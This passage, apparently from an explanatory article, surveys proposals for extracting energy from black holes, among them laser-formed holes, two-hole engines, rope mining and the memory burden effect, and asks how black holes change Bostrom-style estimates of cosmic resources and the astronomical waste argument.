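| 0.6 | 0.9 | 160 | 1.8 kg | 3.5 years |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 56 | 0.63 kg | 16–17 years |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 14 | 0.15 kg | 130–140 years |
| 6.7 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.012 kg | about 5,000 years |

A huge spherical gamma-ray laser could make a small black hole by focusing enough light on one point for the light's own gravity to form a horizon. The laser would need about a billion tonnes of active material. Crane and Westmoreland propose charging it for a year with a solar panel a few hundred kilometres across, orbiting close to the Sun. After the stars die, the energy would have to come from another source, such as accretion onto a large black hole.

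Álvarez-Domínguez, Garay and colleagues argue in *No black holes from light* (2024) that the laser wouldn't work. Light that converges from many directions creates such strong electric fields that it turns into pairs of electrons and positrons, which carry the energy away before a horizon can form. They apply this to any hole with a radius between 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁸ metres, which includes all of Crane and Westmoreland's.

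The physicist Don Page disputes the general claim in *Light Black Holes from Light* (2025), which shows that two flat pulses of light colliding head-on could form a black hole while losing very little energy to pairs. He still considers it "highly implausible" that any foreseeable human activity will do this. So the laser breaks no known law of physics, but the spherical design probably fails.

Feeding the hole matters even more because an unfed hole, like a battery, never returns more energy than its makers put in. If a civilization could drop matter in as fast as the hole evaporates, the hole would turn any kind of matter into radiation with almost no loss. Crane and Westmoreland admit that nobody knows whether such a tiny hole can absorb matter quickly enough.

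A rough estimate suggests that the two-million-tonne hole can't be fed fast enough. It needs 150 grams of matter a second, all of which must pass through a target hundreds of times narrower than a proton. A beam moving at nearly the speed of light would have to be about ten million times as dense as an atomic nucleus. Slower matter is easier to capture, but the hole's own radiation would tend to blow it away. Crane and Westmoreland suggest using a cluster of holes or giving the hole an electric charge, but they don't calculate whether either would be enough.

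### An engine between two holes

Opatrný and Richterek's main proposal in 2012 was an engine that uses a small, hot black hole as its heat source and a large, cold one as its heat sink. Each hole sits in a mirrored box filled with radiation at the hole's own temperature. Radiation from the hot box expands and cools as it does work on a piston, which then pushes it into the cold box. The small hole gets hotter as it loses mass and eventually disappears.

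An ideal engine leaves the total entropy unchanged. A hole's entropy is proportional to M², so two holes of masses M₁ and M₂ end up as one of mass √(M₁² + M₂²), and the work is

W = (M₁ + M₂ − √(M₁² + M₂²)) c²

For two equal holes, the limit is 29.3% of their combined rest-mass energy. The same fraction can be extracted from the spin of a hole at maximum spin, because both limits come from keeping the total horizon area constant. The collision that produced GW250114 released only about 5%.

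The engine is extremely slow because the cold hole can't absorb heat at its own temperature any faster than it would radiate that heat. In Opatrný and Richterek's example, a solar-mass hole serves as the sink for a hole of 7.8 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, which is as hot as the Sun's core. The power is on the order of 10⁻¹⁴ watts, and extracting all the energy would take about 10³⁹ years. A sky colder than both holes is a better sink because it can absorb waste heat at any rate.

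### Mining with ropes and boxes

A civilization might be able to extract energy from a large black hole faster than the hole radiates it unaided. Most of the radiation emitted just above the horizon falls back in, because light there escapes only if it heads almost straight up. This leaves a thin, very hot atmosphere around the hole. In the early 1980s, William Unruh and Robert Wald proposed lowering a box into this atmosphere on a rope, filling it with radiation and pulling the box back out. Their method would empty a hole in a time proportional to its mass M instead of M³.

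Brown (2012), in *Tensile Strength and the Mining of Black Holes*, objects that no rope could be strong enough. Stretching a rope never has to take more energy than making new rope, so its tension can't exceed its mass per unit length times c². Carbon nanotubes reach about a hundred-millionth of this limit. Even a rope at the limit could support only its own weight down to the horizon, with no strength left for a box.

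A shorter rope can carry a small box, but it reaches only the thin upper atmosphere. If many ropes are used, they collapse into a black hole if they are too heavy, and the hot radiation melts them if they are too light. Brown also shows that the boxes are unnecessary, because radiation would travel up bare strings hung through the horizon just as fast.

With a given type of ideal rope, the time to empty the hole grows as M³, just as the evaporation time does, but is shorter by a constant factor. If a civilization could choose the best rope for each hole, the time would grow as M². Ignoring numerical factors, this would be about 10²⁵ years for a solar-mass hole, with an average power above 10¹⁴ watts.

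In his article *Could Black Hole Energy Save Humanity's Future?* (Scientific American, 2015), Brown says flatly that the plan won't work. His own limits don't rule it out in theory, but getting 10¹⁴ watts would take about 10³⁸ ropes, each weighing roughly 10⁻¹¹ kilograms per metre and strong enough to hold more than 100 tonnes. No known material is nearly that strong for its weight.

### Memory burden

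All of these evaporation figures assume that Hawking's formula holds until the hole is almost gone. The physicist Gia Dvali and his collaborators argue that the information stored in a black hole slows its evaporation, an effect they call memory burden. As *Non-Cold Dark Matter from Memory-Burdened Primordial Black Holes* (2026) explains the idea, a large hole can store a great deal of information using almost no energy, but the energy needed rises as the hole shrinks, and this resists further shrinking. According to *Black Holes beyond General Relativity* (2026), normal evaporation would end by the half-decay time at the latest. After that, the hole would either become extremely long-lived or decay in some new way.

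This could ruin the hole as a power source. If the emission rate fell by a factor equal to the hole's entropy, the proton-sized hole described above would become roughly 10⁴⁰ times fainter while still holding about half its original energy.

The memory burden hypothesis remains unsettled. *Why There is No Memory Burden in Holographic Space-time Models* (Banks, 2026) presents models in which a hole stores information and still evaporates normally. *The Forgetful Black Hole* (Ong, 2026) notes that these models may not describe real black holes, but takes them as evidence that storing information isn't enough by itself to change evaporation. Evaporation must also leave a lasting record in the hole, and that record must affect later emission. Ong calculates that small random effects would nearly cancel out, leaving a change of only about one part in 10³⁹ for a solar-mass hole. A large change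 needs effects that all act in the same direction, or that stay correlated over a huge number of emitted particles.

Ong's calculations also matter for the plan to feed small holes. In some of his models, a hole that shrinks and then regains its original mass is still affected by the earlier evaporation and shines less brightly than before. Feeding a hole might therefore restore its mass but not its full power output.

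## What black holes add to estimates of cosmic resources

In an early work of physical eschatology, *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) argued that life could last forever on a limited supply of energy. He assumed that life could adapt to any temperature and that thinking would slow in proportion to the temperature. Each thought produces a fixed amount of entropy (about 10²³ bits for a human thought lasting roughly a second), so a colder thinker uses less energy per thought.

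Cooling alone isn't enough. The power a society needs falls as the square of its temperature, but the most heat it can radiate falls as the cube, so below a certain temperature it can't get rid of its waste heat. Dyson's answer was hibernation, with the radiators still running while everyone sleeps. Suppose that the temperature and the share of time spent awake both fall as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Then

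total thinking ∝ ∫ t^(−3/4) dt, which grows without limit

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−9/8) dt, which stays finite

A society as complex as present-day humanity would need, for all time, about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Frautschi (1982), in *Entropy in an Expanding Universe*, looked for an energy supply that would never end. He imagined a civilization that tows black holes together from an ever larger territory and lives on the merged hole's Hawking radiation. If the hole is too light, it evaporates before the next ones arrive, and if it is too heavy, it hardly radiates. The best compromise is a mass that grows as t^(1/3), which keeps the hole's lifetime proportional to the age of the universe. The power then falls as t^(−2/3), slowly enough for the total energy to grow without limit.

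Frautschi found what he called a fatal flaw in his scheme. Quantum tunnelling makes even cold solid matter flow and change over immense times, so the structures around the hole need constant repair. Their mass grows as t^(1/3) while the hole's power shrinks, so the repairs eventually take more power than the hole provides.

Frautschi's and Dyson's schemes both assume a universe whose expansion doesn't accelerate. Krauss and Starkman (2000) showed in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that acceleration moves distant matter permanently out of reach, which ends Frautschi's supply of new black holes. Acceleration also gives space a minimum temperature, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which defeats Dyson's plan because the energy needed for each thought stops falling. At that temperature, a solar mass converted entirely into energy would power a total of nearly 10⁷⁷ moments of human consciousness.

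Krauss and Starkman think life cannot last forever even if the universe's expansion does not accelerate, because a hibernating society needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and eventually breaks. They also considered using black holes to collect background radiation, since a hole's capture area grows as the square of its mass. The collected energy is finite unless the hole starts with roughly 10,000 times the mass of the visible universe. They add that a finite supply could support life with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years. The size of the supply therefore matters more than whether it is infinite.

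### What the well-known totals count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known estimate of cosmic resources in *Superintelligence* (2014). Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of reach. Collectors around a star like the Sun could power about 10⁴⁷ computer operations a second, which is roughly what the kT ln 2 limit allows at room temperature. If a typical star shines for 10¹⁸ seconds, the total for all the reachable stars is at least 10⁸⁵ operations. Simulating a human brain for a century might take 10²⁷ operations, so this would be enough for 10⁵⁸ simulated lives of that length.

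All of this energy is starlight. Bostrom adds that the true number is probably much larger, because a civilization might use reversible computing, colder computers, or other energy sources such as dark matter, but he doesn't list black holes.

In the first sentence of "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom laments that "unused energy is being flushed down black holes", but his estimates count only what stars can support. He calculated that for each century humanity delays settling the local supercluster of galaxies, about 10³⁸ potential lives are lost if people run on computers, or about 10²³ if they are biological. He also cited a much higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, based on the growth of entropy.

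That figure comes from the astronomer Milan Ćirković and is also based on starlight. In 2002, he took the light that the supercluster emits in a century, assumed that a civilization could use a tenth of it, and divided by the energy needed to process one bit at the temperature of today's sky. This gave about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits, which he divided by Dyson's 10²³ bits per human to get 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives.

But Dyson's number covers one moment of a human life, and Ćirković used it as if it covered a whole lifetime. Correcting for the roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds in a century gives about 2 × 10³⁷ lives. This is slightly below Bostrom's figure for computers, so the apparent gain of eight powers of ten disappears.

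In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark compares how much mass different methods could turn into usable energy. His figures are 0.08% for a Dyson sphere that runs until the Sun dies, 0.7% for hydrogen fusion, 29% for an engine driven by a black hole's spin (of the hole's mass, not the fuel's), 42% for a Dyson sphere around a quasar (a brightly accreting giant black hole) and 90% for black hole evaporation. He also guesses 50% for a "sphalerizer", a hypothetical device that would heat matter until its quarks turned into lighter particles. If anyone could build one, black holes would lose much of their advantage.

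### The corrected total

The Sun turns about 0.07% of its mass into light over its life. The table compares this with the energy a black hole could release from the same matter. The last column makes the same comparison for a small red dwarf, which converts about 0.5% of its mass because it mixes its gas thoroughly and burns nearly all its hydrogen.

| Use of the star's matter | Share of the fuel's rest-mass energy | Gain over starlight, Sun-like star | Gain over starlight, small red dwarf |
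| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accretion, hole without spin | 5.7% | 80 times | 12 times |
| Accretion, hole at maximum spin | 42% | 600 times | 86 times |
| Complete conversion | 100% | 1,400 times | 200 times |

Black holes therefore increase the estimate for Sun-like stars by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would raise Bostrom's 10⁸⁵ operations to between 10⁸⁷ and 10⁸⁸. The gain is smaller for red dwarfs, the most common stars.

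The accretion rows are more credible than the last row because quasars already convert matter to energy at these efficiencies. A civilization would only need to deliver the fuel and collect the light. The complete conversion in the last row depends on feeding a tiny black hole as fast as it evaporates, which may be impossible.

Matter outside stars could raise the total further. Stars hold less than a tenth of ordinary matter, and most of the rest is gas, which would work equally well as fuel if anyone could gather it. There is also about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. Dark matter would give off almost no light as it fell into a black hole, but it would add to the hole's mass, which Hawking radiation would eventually release as energy.

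A gain of 100 or even 1,000 times is small compared with the uncertainty about how the energy would be used. Bostrom estimates 10³⁵ lives if people live on habitable planets, 10⁴³ if they live in rotating space habitats, and 10⁵⁸ if they are simulated.

### Waiting for a colder universe

The temperature at which a civilization computes could matter far more than its source of power. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* that a joule could power up to 10³⁰ times as much computing in the colder far future as it can today. They conclude that a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should gather its raw materials and then wait.

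The factor is today's background temperature, 2.7 kelvin, divided by the minimum, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Ćirković and Radujkov (2001), in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, calculated that the background radiation would reach the minimum in about 1.1 trillion years. They expect it to take many powers of ten longer, because other sources of radiation will keep the sky warmer.

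The full gain is probably out of reach. Krauss and Starkman point out that a body radiates poorly when the wavelength of its heat is much larger than the body. At the minimum temperature, the typical wavelength is larger than the region of space a civilization could ever observe. A radiator one light year across would work well down to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ kelvin, which still gives a gain of 10¹⁹. At that temperature, however, it could shed only enough heat to erase about one bit a year.

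Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel raised a more basic objection in 2019. They pointed out that a computer can pass entropy to any physical system that isn't already maximally disordered, whereas the case for waiting assumes it can dispose of entropy only by heating the sky. For example, a computer can erase a random bit from its memory by swapping it for a zero on a tape full of zeros. In principle the swap needs no energy, and each erased bit uses up one zero on the tape, whatever the temperature.

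On this view, the universe runs out of room for more entropy. In *Entropy production and the maximum entropy of the universe*, Patel and Lineweaver call the difference between the universe's present entropy and its maximum the entropy gap, and treat it as a measure of the remaining free energy. They put the present entropy of the observable universe at about 10¹⁰⁴ k, most of it in supermassive black holes. Cosmologists disagree on whether the maximum is constant, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

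The reply seems right that a civilization needn't stay idle, since it can use today's ordered systems now and still save its fuel. But when waste heat is radiated to the sky, each joule can erase more bits if the sky is colder, which is some reason to save part of the fuel.

### Black holes as a store for entropy

A black hole can hold more entropy than anything else of the same mass. Frautschi estimated that a galaxy's central hole could grow to hold 10⁹⁸ k. Because the entropy grows as the square of the mass, merging two equal holes doubles the total entropy they can hold, if they lose no mass. A joule of waste heat at the temperature of a solar-mass hole carries about 40 million times as much entropy as a joule at the temperature of today's sky.

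As with the two-hole engine, the problem is that a hole absorbs heat this cold very slowly. A solar-mass hole would absorb only a few hundred bits a second. The Milky Way's central hole could hold far more bits but would absorb only about one every four hours. A civilization could send warmer heat, which would flow much faster, but each bit would require more energy. At 2.7 kelvin, each bit would require as much energy as sending the heat to the sky, so the hole would offer no advantage.

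A black hole is therefore an enormous resource that can be used only very slowly. It could serve a civilization that thinks extremely slowly or uses a great many black holes at once. The ordered matter and fuel that Bennett and his colleagues consider would be more useful to a civilization that needs to work faster.

### The argument from astronomical waste

Bostrom argues that humanity loses an enormous amount of value for every year it delays settling space. His argument depends on three premises: a civilization could use the energy available in space, delay destroys that energy, and more energy means more value. Black holes are mainly relevant to the second premise.

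If starlight were the only energy source, a Sun-like star would use up about one part in 10 billion of its supply each year. Black holes add to that supply because a burnt-out star's matter still holds more than 99% of its rest-mass energy, which accretion or evaporation might later release. A year of uncollected sunlight wastes less than one part in 10¹³ of the star's total rest-mass energy. A civilization would also have to collect the gas that the Sun will blow off before it becomes a white dwarf, which will amount to nearly half the Sun's mass.

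Only part of the energy that Bostrom describes as flushed down black holes is lost. When gas falls in today, it gives off light, and that energy is lost. The rest stays in the hole's mass, where a later civilization could in principle extract it.

Expansion is the larger loss. The philosopher Toby Ord, in "The Edges of Our Universe" (2021), studied how much of the universe humanity could ever affect. A spacecraft leaving today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year of delay takes about one light year off that radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by

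3 / (16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5 billion per year

This is more than 2,000 times the share of rest-mass energy that a Sun-like star radiates in a year. The waste argument therefore still holds, but most of the waste is matter carried out of reach, and starlight is a very small part of it. How much a civilization loses by waiting depends on how far it means to go. Gravity holds the Local Group (the Milky Way, Andromeda and their smaller neighbours) together, so the group will stay within reach, and a civilization that never planned to leave it would lose very little by waiting.

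A civilization could also bring in matter from far away. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, estimates that everything outside the Local Group will be out of reach in about 100 billion years. He imagines a civilization surrounding distant stars with collectors and using the stars' light to propel them inward at up to a tenth of the speed of light. In 30 billion years, this could give the Local Group several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise have. That gain is larger than the gain from accretion, and doing both would multiply the two gains. Hooper leaves out heavy stars that would burn out on the journey, but a civilization could still use them as fuel for black holes.

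Hooper's scheme needs engines that convert nearly all of a star's light into kinetic energy, but he does not explain how they would work. Such engines would bring the Sun to 1.2% of the speed of light in a billion years. A mirror that reflected the Sun's light in one direction would bring it to only about 0.007% in the same time.

The same doubt applies to black holes, since nobody knows whether any civilization will build machines to draw power from them. Opatrný and Richterek write that their two-hole engine will probably not be used within the next 10¹¹ years. Bostrom intends his total as a lower bound based on designs that engineers have at least outlined, so he has good reason to leave out more speculative sources. But even an unlikely technology can matter to an expected total. A 10% chance of collecting energy from accretion would raise the expected supply from Sun-like stars about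 9 to 60 times.

A civilization also has to survive long enough to use the fuel. With a one-in-a-billion chance of dying out each year, it would have practically no chance of outlasting the stars. Starting early would reduce this problem, since accretion works just as well today. A civilization able to take stars apart could feed them to a black hole without waiting for them to burn out.

Whether more energy means more value is an ethical question that physics can't settle. The idea that it does is most natural for someone who thinks that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Someone who cares mainly about people who already exist, or will exist anyway, has much less reason to mind wasted energy. More energy could also support more suffering. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that known physics makes the value we can reach finite, and that the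 matter available to an expanding civilization grows at most as the cube of time. Black holes could still add a great deal within that limit, but the limit doesn't imply that value rises in proportion to energy.

Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying, and that cutting it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's rate supports this, since cosmic expansion takes about 50 million years to remove 1% of what humanity could reach. Black holes strengthen the case for patience because they keep the matter that stays within reach valuable long after its stars have gone out.
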